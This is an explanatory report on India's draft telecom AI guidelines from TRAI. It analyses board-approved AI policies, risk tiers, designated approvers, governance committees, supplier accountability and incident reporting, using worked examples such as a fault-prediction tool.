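# Board-approved AI policies, risk tiers and human oversight in India's draft telecom AI guidelines

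## What the regulator proposed and who would be covered

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) is the statutory regulator of India's telephone and internet operators. It issues rules and directions to them and makes recommendations to the Department of Telecommunications, which grants their licences. On 30 October 2026 TRAI released draft guidelines on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) in telecom networks and services. It gave the public until 27 November to comment, according to Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), a news agency account of the official statement.

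The draft deals mostly with who inside an operator approves an AI system, how the operator ranks its systems by the harm they could do, and how staff supervise them. It is only a proposal, so operators have no duty to follow it at this stage. It gives no date for a final decision, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026).

### What operators use AI for

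Operators use AI to forecast the load on a mobile network, which varies by hour and neighbourhood. Kumar (2026), in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, gives the example of a system that predicts a sudden rise in data traffic in one area so that the operator can assign more capacity there. Similar models learn from past equipment readings which patterns tend to come before a breakdown, so engineers can repair a part before customers lose service.

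Some of these systems also act on their forecasts. After an event on AI in telecoms in January, TRAI (2026) wrote that predictive maintenance, traffic optimisation and anomaly detection were moving operators towards "predictive and self-healing network operations". In a self-healing network, software finds and corrects faults, for instance by rerouting traffic.

Detecting fraud and spam is the other large use of AI. TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, has said that operators are using AI within TRAI's rules to detect and flag both (The Hitavada, *AI becoming integral to how networks are designed, experienced*). TRAI has encouraged this for years. In its recommendations on AI, TRAI (2023) asked for changes to telegraph law and licence conditions so that it could direct operators to monitor bulk messages automatically and continuously for suspicious patterns and senders with a bad reputation.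 Reliance Jio and Bharti Airtel also use AI to identify customers, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. Chatbots answer routine customer service queries.

How far each company has gone is harder to establish. Baburajan (2026), in *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators*, covers Jio, Airtel, Vodafone Idea and the state-owned BSNL, but mostly lists what AI could do for each, which is weak evidence of what they run today. Suppliers are pushing towards more automation. EconoTimes mentions a platform from Nokia and NVIDIA that lets operators build AI agents for use across network operations. These agents are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own.

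### What TRAI fears

TRAI's stated concern is that biased results, shifts in a model's behaviour and deliberate attacks could weaken the resilience of networks, especially in their critical components. Some hypothetical cases make the three easier to picture:

- **Bias:** a fraud filter learns mainly from complaints in large cities. It then misreads the calling habits of migrant workers and blocks their numbers more often than other people's.
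- **Changed behaviour:** a traffic model performs well in testing, but customers move to new phones and new applications, and its forecasts get worse without anyone having touched it. A supplier's software update could have the same effect overnight.
- **Attack:** an intruder feeds false readings to a system that controls radio masts, and the system responds by switching off masts that people need.

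Lahoti warned in September 2026 that wrongly marking a legitimate customer, business or message as harmful during fraud detection could disrupt service, damage a reputation or deny someone access altogether. The Pioneer reported the speech in *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026).

A network fault can also affect people well beyond the operator's own customers. According to the official statement on the draft, telecoms support essential public e-services, trade, emergency response and the country's critical information infrastructure. This partly explains why TRAI wants rules even for AI that makes no decisions about individuals. For example, a bad decision by software that balances traffic between masts could cut off a district, even though the software treats nobody unfairly in the usual sense.

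### The main duties

Each operator would need an AI policy, approved by its board or an equivalent body and reviewed by the operator at least once every financial year. Under that policy, it would classify its AI systems as high, medium or low risk. A designated officer would approve each system before use, and the operator would carry out validation, conformity and impact assessments before deploying or modifying one. An AI Governance and Safety Committee, led by a senior executive, would supervise the systems, which would also be subject to human oversight while in operation. Operators would be responsible for the outcomes of their AI systems, including those bought from vendors. They would record and investigate every AI incident, report critical and high-severity incidents to TRAI, and keep two central databases, one for incidents and one for users' reports of AI-related harm.

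Operators assign risk tiers in advance, based on the harm a system could do, whereas incident severity levels (critical, high, moderate or low) describe something that has already gone wrong. Free Press Journal noted that TRAI has not yet defined the criteria for the severity levels or the deadlines for reporting. The draft contains no estimate of what compliance would cost.

### Which companies fall within it

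According to EconoTimes, the draft applies to licensed telecom service providers and to entities with authority to establish, operate, maintain or expand networks. A company in either group is covered if it uses AI in its networks or services, or plans to. Such a company is a "covered entity", which this report also calls an operator.

According to Free Press Journal, the framework applies to entities with a licence under the Telegraph Act or the Telecommunications Act. India is moving from the first law to the second. Under the Indian Telegraph Act of 1885, the government grants licences, now usually in the form of the Unified Licence, which carries a separate authorisation for each kind of service, such as mobile access. The Telecommunications Act 2023 replaces licences with authorisations. Companies with old licences will therefore operate alongside companies with new authorisations for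 some time, and guidelines that cited only one Act would miss part of the industry.

The draft guidelines would cover more than the four national operators. A company that runs network infrastructure but sells nothing to the public would also be covered if it held a network authorisation. Neither EconoTimes nor Free Press Journal reports an exemption for small firms, so on their accounts a local internet provider that rents a chatbot would need a board-approved policy, as Jio would.

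Equipment makers, cloud companies and software developers are in neither group as suppliers, so the draft would apply to their products only through the operators that use them. Baburajan points out that all four national operators depend on several outside suppliers. An operator would have to answer for a supplier's model even though it may never have seen how the model works.

The words "plans to" also mean that an operator would have to set up a policy and a committee before its first AI system was running.

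### How the draft came about

TRAI's work on the subject began in June 2019, when the Department of Telecommunications asked it for advice on using AI and big data to improve service quality, spectrum management, network security and reliability. TRAI held a conference in August 2020 and published a consultation paper, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector*, on 5 August 2022. Comments were due by 16 September and replies to other parties' comments by 30 September.

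The recommendations, published on 20 July 2023, went well beyond telecoms. TRAI argued that AI would also affect health care, finance, education and farming, and that a framework for one industry would not be enough on its own. It asked the government to "immediately" set up an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, with an advisory board drawn from ministries, industry and academia. The authority would regulate uses of AI according to their risk, with legally binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people. It would also have written a model governance framework for organisations that deploy AI. TRAI's 2026 draft is roughly such a framework for a single industry.

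TRAI has also broadened its criteria for risk. In 2023, its test for binding rules was whether a use directly affected people. The 2026 draft also includes a system's importance to the network and its financial and operational consequences, which brings in traffic management and similar functions.

The statutory authority has not yet been set up. TRAI's chairman said the government was reviewing the recommendations, according to *TRAI’s AI recommendations under government review*. Meanwhile, in July 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology appointed a committee to draft the India AI Governance Guidelines, which are national guidance for all sectors. TRAI now says it wants to apply these guidelines consistently in telecoms. The committee proposed a coordinating group, an expert committee and support for an AI Safety Institute, and left enforcement to existing sectoral regulators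 such as TRAI.

The guidelines rest on seven principles, or "sutras". Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government backgrounder, sets them out as follows:

1. **Trust is the Foundation.** Trust has to extend to the technology, the organisations that build it, the bodies that supervise it and the people who use it.
2. **People First.** Humans should keep meaningful control over AI systems wherever possible, with effective oversight.
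3. **Innovation over Restraint.** Other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
4. **Fairness and Equity.** Developers should avoid bias and discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities.
5. **Accountability.** Responsibility should follow the function each party performs, the risk of harm and the care expected of it.
6. **Understandable by Design.** Users and regulators should get clear explanations, as far as is technically feasible.
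7. **Safety, Resilience and Sustainability.** Systems should be robust, detect anomalies and give early warning, and developers should use resources sparingly.

Much of TRAI's draft has a counterpart in this guidance. The committee recommended a risk classification system, national AI incident reporting, complaint channels, and mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors. Board-approved policies and designated officers do not appear in the Press Information Bureau summary, so TRAI seems to have added them.

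The draft is also in some tension with the committee's advice that regulators choose the least burdensome instrument and avoid "compliance-heavy requirements", such as mandatory approvals, unless they are necessary. Under TRAI's draft, every AI system would need approval, including those in the lowest risk tier. TRAI could reply that this approval comes from the operator's own officer, so nobody has to wait for the regulator, but requiring it for every system still fits poorly with the principle called Innovation over Restraint.

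Official sources give different dates for the release of the national guidelines. The statement on TRAI's draft, as carried by Prokerala, says February 2026. But the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced on 5 November 2025 that the ministry had unveiled them that day, and this is the date to use. The later date probably comes from the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. The government's backgrounder of 15 February describes the guidelines as "releasing" at the summit, even though its own references include a document from November 2025. Both dates appear to refer to the same text, since the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) have four parts, ending with practical guidance for industry and regulators, and the backgrounder covers the same four. The government seems to have launched the document in November and presented it again to an international audience three months later.

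TRAI held its own session at that summit, titled "Responsible AI in Telecom", on 20 February 2026. Operators attended, along with equipment makers such as Ericsson and Nokia. The summary in Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections* describes a tiered approach, with self-regulation for low-risk uses and stricter obligations for high-risk ones. It traces this approach to TRAI's 2023 recommendations and to 2024 guidelines on sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out new technology). The panel also raised concerns about attacks that use AI and about AI's energy use. The October draft is stricter on low-risk systems than the summary suggests, since they too would have to go through classification and sign-off.

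Lahoti gave the clearest preview of the draft on 14 September 2026, at an event held by the industry body COAI. He called on operators to assess risks, log automated decisions and test models before deployment, and he asked whether staff could override a wrong decision and keep services running. He warned against regulation that prescribes too much, and against leaving a new technology alone until problems surface. He preferred to regulate by outcomes and risks, without tying the industry to one technical design.

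Six weeks later, the draft kept most of this but differed in emphasis on one point. Lahoti had said in September that high-impact systems should retain human oversight, while Jagran's *AI के सुरक्षित इस्तेमाल पर TRAI सख्त* (2026), a Hindi news agency report, reports that the draft stresses the need for human oversight of all AI systems.

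## Board approval of an operator's AI policy

TRAI's draft would make AI a board-level matter by having an operator's directors approve its AI policy. Shareholders appoint the board of directors to supervise the business. The board chooses the chief executive and approves the budget and accounts, but usually leaves daily operations to managers.

### What the board would approve

Free Press Journal lists five subjects for the policy: risk assessment, deployment approvals, data governance, human oversight and the handling of consumer grievances. The press accounts give little detail beyond these headings. Going by their ordinary meanings, the policy would set out how the operator assesses the harm a system could do and which steps staff must complete before it goes live. It would also say which data the operator may feed to its systems and who may see that data, when employees must check a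 system's decisions or switch it off, and how customers can complain about a decision and have it corrected.

Board approval of an AI policy is a fairly limited act. Suppose an operator buys software that detects and blocks phone numbers used for scams. The operator's AI policy might let the software block a number for at most two hours before an employee reviews the case. The board approves that rule, while the designated officer examines the software. If the software wrongly blocks 400 numbers in its first month, managers may report this to the board, but receiving the report doesn't commit the directors to anything. Certifying compliance would commit them most, because they would sign a statement that the operator had followed its rules all year, and that statement could turn out to be false.

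The press accounts describe only the lighter duties. According to Kumar, the board would approve the creation of the AI Governance and Safety Committee as well as the policy. Neither Kumar nor EconoTimes mentions regular reports to the board or a certificate of compliance. As described, the rules could let a board approve a policy and hear nothing about how it was working until someone proposed a change.

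The yearly review requirement is also loose, because an operator has to review its policy only once in each financial year, which in India usually runs from April to March. Reviews in April 2027 and March 2029 would meet the requirement despite being 23 months apart. EconoTimes reports that the operator must do the review but does not say whether the board has to take part, so managers could perhaps do it alone and go back to the directors only for amendments. TRAI could fix both problems by requiring the board to approve the policy again within twelve months of each approval.

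According to Kumar, the committee would also review the AI systems themselves at least once every financial year, separately from the yearly policy review. It would make sense to review the systems first, so that whoever reviews the policy knows which of its rules have failed in practice.

### A national operator and a small internet provider

The draft allows approval by the board "or an equivalent governing body", in EconoTimes' words. The press accounts do not define the phrase. It probably covers organisations without a board of directors, such as partnerships, where the partners together make the decisions a board would. It is unlikely to let a company with a board delegate approval to a committee of managers, because the requirement would then add little to ordinary management.

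A national operator can easily meet the duty on paper, because its board meets several times a year and already approves policies on many subjects. But the directors may be many levels of management away from the engineers who run the traffic software, and a policy that has to cover traffic software, fraud filters and chatbots can easily become too general to guide decisions. Almost any arrangement would satisfy "Staff shall exercise appropriate oversight", for example. A rule that the network must be able to run for a day with its traffic software switched off would be harder to write, but the engineers would know what to build and the finance department would know what to pay for.

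A small local internet provider might have 4,000 customers in one town and two directors, who also run the network. It might rent a chatbot and use a supplier's software to spot faults. Even a private company in India normally needs at least two directors, so the provider would have a board, and the draft's phrase about equivalent bodies would make no difference to it. The directors would know their systems well and could approve a policy in an evening.

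Board approval adds little scrutiny at a company where the same two people write the policy, approve it and carry it out. One of them would probably also be the designated officer. They may also be unable to answer the policy's data governance questions, such as where the chatbot's supplier stores customers' messages and whether it trains its models on them, so the useful part of the exercise would be asking the supplier. The policy itself could probably fit on two pages covering what the chatbot may and may not tell customers, how a customer reaches a person, and who switches off the fault software when it malfunctions.

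### The Reserve Bank's earlier proposal

There is a close precedent in Indian finance. In August 2025 the Reserve Bank of India (2025), the country's central bank, published a committee's report on AI in the financial sector, known as the FREE-AI report after its proposed Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, chaired the committee, which included a senior official of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. That ministry issued the national AI guidelines three months later, and their seven "sutras" appear in the FREE-AI report under the same names.

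The fourteenth of the committee's 26 recommendations was that banks and other regulated financial firms should adopt a board-approved AI policy. The report is therefore a likely model for TRAI's requirement, although the official statement on the draft, as published by Prokerala, mentions only the national guidelines.

The committee wanted the policy to cover more than the five subjects in Free Press Journal's list. It listed governance structure, accountability, risk appetite, operational safeguards, auditability, consumer protection, disclosures about AI, the life cycle of models, and liability. Of these, risk appetite, the amount of risk a firm will accept in return for some benefit, is most clearly a matter for directors. For example, an operator might save electricity by letting software put radio masts into sleep mode at night, which would slightly raise the chance that a village loses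 its signal. Engineers can estimate that chance, but whether the saving is worth it is a decision about the business and its customers. TRAI could usefully add risk appetite to its list.

The committee also suggested that industry bodies prepare a template policy for small firms that lack the skills to write their own, and it attached an outline to its report. It recommended a more tolerant approach to compliance for low-risk AI. The press accounts of TRAI's draft mention no template, though an association of internet providers could write one without waiting for the regulator.

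FREE-AI is a set of proposals, so it did not by itself oblige any bank to adopt a policy. In its press release, *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025), the central bank said the committee had submitted its report, which the bank was placing on its website. The committee marked its recommendation on board policies as "medium term".

### What company law already requires

Indian company law does not mention AI, but directors' existing duties apply to its use. Section 166 of the Companies Act 2013 requires a director to act in good faith for the benefit of the company's members as a whole, and in the best interests of the company, its employees, its shareholders and the community. It also requires "due and reasonable care, skill and diligence" and independent judgment. A director who knew that faulty traffic software had twice cut off a city and asked no questions would be hard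 to defend under that standard.

Section 134 covers the report that the board attaches to the company's accounts each year. The report must normally include a statement on the company's risk management policy, including any risks that the board thinks could threaten the company's existence. The directors must also state that they devised proper systems to ensure compliance with all applicable laws, and that those systems were adequate and working effectively.

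The press accounts of TRAI's draft mention no certificate of compliance. But if the guidelines became binding law, this second statement, which directors make each year under section 134, would arguably cover them too. Directors would then be vouching for the operator's systems for complying with the AI rules, whether or not TRAI asked them to.

The Act sets narrower liability for independent directors, who sit on the board without being managers or having significant business ties to the company. Under section 149, they are liable only for acts or omissions that they knew about through board processes and consented to or connived in, or where they failed to act diligently. If the board voted on an AI policy, the minutes would show that a director knew how the operator meant to control its systems, which would make it harder to plead ignorance later. The minutes could also protect the director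 by showing that the board had considered the risks and adopted reasonable rules.

The draft would add little to directors' duties in principle, but it would add a written AI policy that must be reviewed by a set date. General duties of care tend to come up in court after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator can ask to see a policy at any time.

### The argument for board approval

The case for involving the board depends on four claims:

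1. AI failures can harm the whole company.
2. The board controls the money and the senior staff needed to prevent them.
3. Having to approve a policy makes directors informed and answerable.
4. Informed and answerable directors change what the company does.

The first claim is clearly true of software that manages network traffic, but much less true of a chatbot that answers questions about bills. One could also object that ordinary software can bring down a network, yet nobody asks boards to approve a policy on it.

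The FREE-AI committee described a difference that partly answers this objection. A broken server usually stops working and people notice, whereas an AI model can keep running without raising any alarm while its answers get steadily worse, because the data it receives no longer resembles its training data. A company that waits for a visible breakdown may therefore find the problem late. This supports having a policy on monitoring, but it hardly shows that every chatbot deserves a director's attention. The draft handles that reasonably well, because the board approves one policy for all systems, and that policy can set lighter requirements for lower-risk ones.

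Decisions about spending, staffing and company-wide responsibilities belong at the top of a company. The head of network engineering can write an excellent rule on human oversight and still be unable to hire people for the night shift. Baburajan expects that the framework could require new spending on risk management, internal audit, cybersecurity and training, and argues that it would make AI the responsibility of the whole company, not just the engineering or IT department.

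However, a board can have legal control over an operator's AI without having real control. Reliance Jio's telecom company belongs to a larger group, and BSNL belongs to the government. A subsidiary's board may approve a policy whose budget, and perhaps whose AI models, come from the parent company. A small provider's board may fully control its own budget but have no influence over a large software supplier. Approval should still start with the board of the company that holds the licence, because TRAI regulates that company and its directors can refuse to deploy a system if the parent or the supplier will not give them what they need to run it safely.

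The third claim is open to more doubt. Few directors can judge how a machine-learning model behaves, and managers who want approval have some reason to make the policy look simple. The easiest policy to approve is a list of general principles that would suit a bank or a hospital just as well. Templates make this worse, since a company can adopt one without thinking about its own systems. Yearly reviews may then leave the substance of the policy unchanged.

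With the right help, directors could assess an AI policy without being AI specialists, much as they approve accounts without being accountants. For accounts, they rely on auditors and finance staff, and they learn to ask where the large uncertainties lie. The FREE-AI committee recommended building knowledge of AI at every level of a firm, including the board. But auditors work to detailed standards and have their own legal duties, and a manager presenting an AI policy may have neither. The comparison therefore works best where someone independent of the development team has examined the systems and can speak directly to the directors.

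TRAI could also make boilerplate easier to spot by asking operators to name their most important systems in the policy, state who can switch each one off and set a limit for wrongly blocked numbers. These details are difficult to copy from another company, and directors can understand them without technical training. For example, a director can ask whether 400 wrongly blocked customers a month is acceptable without knowing how a fraud filter works.

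A policy reviewed once a year can stay current even if a supplier updates its model every month, because a good policy contains rules that still apply after an update. An example is "Test every new version against last month's data before switching over."

Work done under the policy has to happen more often than the board's yearly review. The FREE-AI committee proposed that firms update their inventory of AI systems every six months. It also wanted firms to attack their own medium- and high-risk systems to find weaknesses, known as red teaming, at least twice a year and before every major model update. TRAI's yearly cycle would be adequate for the board if the policy specified which events trigger an earlier review, such as a serious incident or the first use of a system that acts without a person's approval.

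### What the survey of financial firms shows

The value of requiring board approval depends on whether directors' involvement changes practice, which is also the hardest claim to test. The FREE-AI report contains useful figures from two surveys the central bank carried out in early 2025. Its supervision department sent a brief questionnaire to 612 banks, lenders and other supervised firms, which together held close to 90% of the sector's assets. Its fintech department questioned 76 firms in more depth, including some technology companies, and then interviewed the technology or digital chiefs of 55 of them.

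Only 127 of the 612 firms (20.8%) were using or developing AI, and that measure is generous because a firm counted as an adopter if it had even one application in use or in development. Adoption varied greatly with size. The smallest urban co-operative banks reported no AI at all, and fewer than 10% of the larger co-operatives had adopted it, compared with 27% of 171 non-bank lenders. The committee attributed the gap to limited capacity, a weak business case and the cost of infrastructure.

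About one-third of respondents had some kind of board-level framework for overseeing AI, and these were mainly large public and private sector banks. The committee did not say which survey this figure came from. It can hardly be a third of all 612 firms, because that would be 204, and India has only a few dozen sizeable public and private sector banks. The respondents were more likely the 127 firms that used AI or the 76 in the smaller survey. A quarter of respondents had formal processes for dealing with AI incidents or failures.

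The controls inside the 127 firms that reported using AI were thin:

| Practice | Share of the 127 firms |
|---|---|
| Retrained models periodically | 37% |
| Checked for bias and fairness, in development only | 35% |
| Relied on a human in the loop | 28% |
| Watched for drift in data or models | 21% |
| Kept audit logs | 18% |
| Audited systems regularly | 14% |
| Monitored performance in real time | 14% |

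If the one-third figure refers to the 127 firms, about 42 had a board-level framework but only about 23 kept audit logs, so at least 19 had a framework and no logs. Audit logs are among the most basic records for finding out what a system did. The frameworks may have been new, or only a few lines in a general risk policy. The calculation doesn't hold if the figure came from the smaller survey, but it is a reason to expect less from board approval than the argument for it implies.

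The survey does not show whether board frameworks improve controls, because the committee did not report whether firms with them had better controls than firms without them. A simple comparison would also be misleading. Large banks have more money, specialists and supervision, so they would probably have both the frameworks and better controls even if neither caused the other. Incident counts can mislead too, because a board's interest may lead staff to record problems they used to ignore, making incidents appear to rise as the company gets safer.

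A better test would follow the same companies before and after their boards adopted a policy. It would measure outcomes that do not depend on staff choosing to report them, such as how long wrongly blocked customers wait to get their service back. Telecom operators would suit this test because their networks record outages and blocked numbers automatically. TRAI could ask operators for a year of these figures from before the policy takes effect.

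The surveys give some support to the idea that companies want rules of this sort. According to the committee, 85% of respondents to the in-depth survey, or 68 firms, saw a need for a regulatory framework (though 68 of 76 respondents would be 89%). In interviews, firms asked for guidance on subjects such as data privacy, bias and the use of outside language models, with requirements in proportion to risk. They were asking for clear instructions more than for board approval, and an operator's directors would need much the same instructions to write a sound policy.

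## Who approves each system and who answers for it

An operator has to apply the general rules in its AI policy to each system it wants to use. Suppose a mobile operator is considering a tool that predicts faults in its 50,000 radio units, which send and receive signals at its masts. The units constantly report their temperature, power use and error counts, and the supplier's model uses these readings to list the units likely to fail in the next month. Engineers then decide which ones to visit.

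Under TRAI's draft, the tool would go through roughly these steps:

1. The operator gives the tool a risk tier, using the criteria in its policy.
2. It carries out validation, conformity and impact assessments.
3. The designated officer approves or refuses the tool.
4. Employees monitor the tool and step in when it makes mistakes.
5. The AI Governance and Safety Committee reviews it at least once every financial year.
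6. The operator repeats the assessments before modifying it.

EconoTimes reports that the approval and the assessments must both come before use, but does not specify their order. Doing the assessments first would make sense, because the officer would otherwise have little information on which to base a decision.

### The three assessments

The press accounts name the assessments but don't define them. Kumar describes them more loosely, as checks on whether a system works correctly, produces fair results and functions reliably. TRAI probably intends something close to the three terms' ordinary meanings in engineering and regulation.

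**Validation** tests whether a system does its job well enough where the operator will use it. Our operator could run the tool for a month without showing its warnings to the engineers, then compare the warnings with what broke. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 units fail that month. The tool warns about 1,200 units, and 400 of those fail. It has caught 80% of the failures, and one in three of its warnings was right.

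Accuracy is nearly useless here because only 1% of the units failed, so a tool that never gave a warning would have been right about 99% of them. The supplier might prefer to advertise its tool's accuracy of 98.2% (49,100 of 50,000 units), but the officer should ask for the other two figures. Whether they are good enough depends on costs. If a visit costs ₹4,000, checking all 1,200 units costs ₹4.8 million, which is worth paying if each prevented failure saves more than ₹12,000.

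**Conformity assessment** checks a product against written requirements, usually a technical standard. India already has such a system for telecom equipment. The Department of Telecommunications notified the rules on 16 May 2025, according to *Notification of Rules under Telecommunications Act 2023*, a summary by the law firm AZB & Partners. What appears to be an earlier draft of those rules (Department of Telecommunications, 2025) provided for recognised assessment bodies. Under that draft, manufacturers, importers, sellers or licensees would pay for compliance and submit test reports to the authority to obtain a certificate.

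The same method is harder to apply to a fault predictor. A laboratory can measure a radio unit's output against a fixed limit, but before it can test a prediction model, someone has to decide which failures the model must catch and how often. Without a common standard, an operator could check the tool only against its own policy and the supplier's specifications. That would catch some problems, but one operator could pass a tool that another would reject.

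**Impact assessment** looks at who could suffer if the system goes wrong and, sometimes, even if it works as intended. In the trial, the tool caught 350 of the 400 failures in cities but only 50 of the 100 in villages, perhaps because older rural units report fewer readings. This gap isn't visible in the overall figure of 80%. If the operator then cut back its routine inspections because it had the tool, villages could get worse service than before. The officer could approve the tool on condition that rural inspections continue.

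It is also unclear who would carry out the assessments. The supplier knows the model best but wants to sell it, and the department that wants the tool may be almost as eager to see it approved. The operator could ask employees outside that department to run the tests, and pay an independent laboratory to examine high-risk systems. The law firm JSA (2025) says the AI Safety Institute's role under the national guidelines includes research, safety testing and drafting standards. The institute could write test methods for everyone to use, since it could hardly test every operator's chatbot itself.

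### The designated officer

The officer's approval would put one person's name on the decision to use a system. In a large company, the purchasing department can assume that the engineers tested a tool while the engineers assume that the supplier did. Someone who has to sign for the tool has good reason to ask for the test results. TRAI's chairman said in his September speech that automation should improve outcomes without obscuring accountability, The Pioneer reported. Requiring a named approver is one fairly easy way to achieve that.

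The press accounts do not give the officer's rank or qualifications, or say whether a company could appoint several officers. The officer's place in the company probably matters most, because an officer who reports to the head of network operations may find it hard to refuse a tool that the head has promised will cut repair costs.

An officer outside that department would be freer to refuse a tool, but might be too cautious. People will blame the officer for approving a bad tool, but hardly ever for the breakdowns that a rejected tool would have prevented. Asking the officer to give written reasons for refusals as well as approvals would help reduce this excess caution.

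The officer's workload could also become a problem. An operator with 60 AI systems, each updated monthly, would have 720 updates a year, or about three every working day. If the officer had to approve each one, approval would soon become a formality. It is unclear whether the draft requires this. According to EconoTimes, the officer approves a system before it is used, while the assessments come before deployment "or modification". On that wording, the operator would have to reassess a modified system but might not need a new approval. TRAI could settle this by requiring fresh approval only when a change could raise the system's risk tier or the new version does worse in the tests.

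Approval before first use is also impossible for systems that operators already run, such as fraud filters. Switching these filters off until the officer had examined them could let more scam calls through. TRAI would need to set a deadline for approving existing systems, preferably with an earlier one for the riskiest.

### The committee and its yearly review

The board-approved committee, led by a senior executive, would look at an operator's systems as a group. According to Kumar, it would review how the systems perform, identify potential risks and make sure the company takes corrective action when needed.

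A committee can notice problems that an officer who examines one tool at a time would miss. For example, the fault predictor and the traffic management software might both depend on the same readings from the masts. Each might look safe by itself, but if the readings stopped, the operator would lose both at once. TRAI's chairman warned in September against this kind of single point of failure.

Reviewing the fault predictor after a year in use would be harder than testing it beforehand. During the trial, engineers ignored the warnings, so the operator could see which units failed. Once engineers start replacing the units on the list, the records no longer show which of them would have failed. The operator can still count the units that fail without a warning. If that number rises from 100 a month to 200, the tool may be getting worse, or the equipment may just be getting older.

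Engineers could get better evidence by testing a sample of the removed parts in a workshop to find out how many were faulty. They could also leave a random sample of the listed units in place at sites where neighbouring masts could take over. The committee would have to ask for these checks early in the year, because it can't recover the evidence afterwards.

The press accounts do not cover who else sits on the committee or whether it could order a system switched off. If the executive who leads the committee also runs the department that buys most of the AI, the committee will be reviewing its leader's decisions. At least one member should come from outside that department.

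The draft also seems to leave open what happens if the officer and the committee disagree. One reasonable rule would let the committee suspend a system the officer had approved, but let only the board overrule the officer's refusal. A manager could not then get a risky tool approved by taking it to whichever of the two was more lenient.

### Answering for a supplier's system

According to EconoTimes, an operator would be accountable for a system's outcomes whether it built the system, bought it or did some of both. The last case is likely to be common. Our operator might buy the fault predictor and then train it further on its own repair records. If the tool then began missing faults, the supplier could blame the repair records, while the operator could blame the original model. Under the draft, TRAI could ask the operator to fix the problem without first deciding who was right.

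This approach is simpler than the accountability principle in the national AI guidelines, which AZB & Partners (2025) summarise as covering both developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use). TRAI would hold only the deployer, the company it regulates, accountable. This is mostly sensible because the operator chooses the tool and decides how far to rely on it. The operator also knows which masts serve a hospital, and the supplier may not.

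The first of two fairly serious objections is that an operator may do everything properly and still suffer a failure. Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) describes operators as directly answerable for anything that goes wrong with their AI. Read literally, that would include the 100 failures a month that even a well-tested predictor misses. TRAI could expect operators to repair the harm in every case, but penalise only those that skipped the tests or ignored the results.

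The other objection is that several operators may buy the same product. If all four national operators used this predictor, each would have to discover the same flaw separately, while the one company able to correct it would have no duty to TRAI. Incident reports could help if operators named the supplier in them.

#### A model that changes by remote update

Many suppliers update their software over the internet. If the supplier of the fault predictor installed a new version overnight, the tool might start catching 60% of failures instead of 80%, and the operator might not know that anything had changed. The draft calls for assessments before a modification, but the press accounts do not define a modification, and it is unclear from them whether a supplier's update counts. Such an update should count, because it can affect the operator's system in the same way as a change the operator makes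 itself.

A full assessment of every update would be slow, and delaying a security fix could leave the network open to attack. The operator could instead agree on targets in advance. For example, the officer could let a new version go live if it catches at least 75% of the failures in last year's data, and at least 45% of those in villages. A version that misses either target would go back for a full assessment. The operator could install urgent security fixes immediately and run the tests within a few days.

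This works only if the operator can hold back an update, which it may not be able to do if the model runs on the supplier's computers. The operator could still send the model the same 1,000 old cases every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's. A sudden change would probably mean the supplier had altered something, but the new version would already be in use.

An operator can also modify a system without changing its software. If engineers let the fault predictor switch off suspect units by itself, a false warning would reduce a mast's capacity instead of causing a wasted visit. TRAI should count such a change of use as a modification, since it could matter more than most updates.

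#### A supplier that refuses access

Suppliers have some good reasons to limit access. The model may be their most valuable asset, and its training data may include confidential records from other customers. But operators can check a lot without the code. To validate the fault predictor, our operator only needs to give it readings and compare its warnings with later failures.

The operator's response should depend on what the supplier refuses. If the supplier withholds the code but allows a trial on the operator's data, the officer can usually reach a decision. If it withholds information on how it built and tested the model, an independent laboratory might examine that material under a confidentiality agreement and report only the results. If it refuses any trial, the operator can't validate the tool and the officer should turn it down.

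An operator that turned the system down would go on finding some faults only after customers lost service. Small providers also have little bargaining power, because a large software company can easily do without their business. A rule that applied to every operator would help them, because a supplier that received the same request from the whole industry might prepare one set of test results for everyone.

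### Contracts and liability

Since suppliers would have no direct duties under the draft, operators would have to get what they need through contracts. For the fault predictor, the main terms would be these:

| What the operator must do | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|
| Assess the tool before use | A trial on the operator's own data, and the supplier's test results |
| Reassess it before a modification | Notice of each update, a list of changes and the right to delay it |
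| Correct or stop the tool | A switch the operator controls, and a quick return to the previous version |
| Investigate incidents | Records of each prediction and model version, and help from the supplier's engineers |
| Report serious incidents to TRAI | Prompt warning of faults found elsewhere, and permission to pass information to TRAI |

The last of these is easy to overlook. Software contracts often contain confidentiality clauses, which could bar an operator from disclosing the details TRAI wants. Operators may also have to renegotiate existing contracts, which could take longer than setting up a committee.

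A contract can also decide who pays for a failure, but that is separate from who answers to TRAI. For example, the tool might give no warning about a unit at an important site, and 30,000 customers lose service for nine hours, costing the operator ₹60 million. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees of ₹20 million, the operator bears at least ₹40 million. Even if the supplier agreed to pay the whole amount, TRAI could ask the operator why it had relied on the tool and what it would change.

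The supplier might also owe nothing if its contract describes the predictions as advice without any guarantee. The operator would still be responsible to TRAI for the outcome.

Indian law on sharing this liability may change. The committee behind the national guidelines concluded that existing laws could deal with many of AI's risks. But it recommended amending the Information Technology Act 2000 to address several new questions, including how to divide liability, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025). For now, much depends on what each operator can negotiate. A national operator may get a higher limit on the supplier's liability, while a small provider will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

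### Incident records and reports

Operators would have to record and investigate every AI incident, so the definition of an incident would determine which problems they look into. In its trial month, the fault predictor gave 800 false warnings and missed 100 failures. If each of these counted as an incident, the operator would have to investigate 900 incidents a month for a tool that was working as expected. If only major outages counted, the tool could get steadily worse without the operator recording any incidents.

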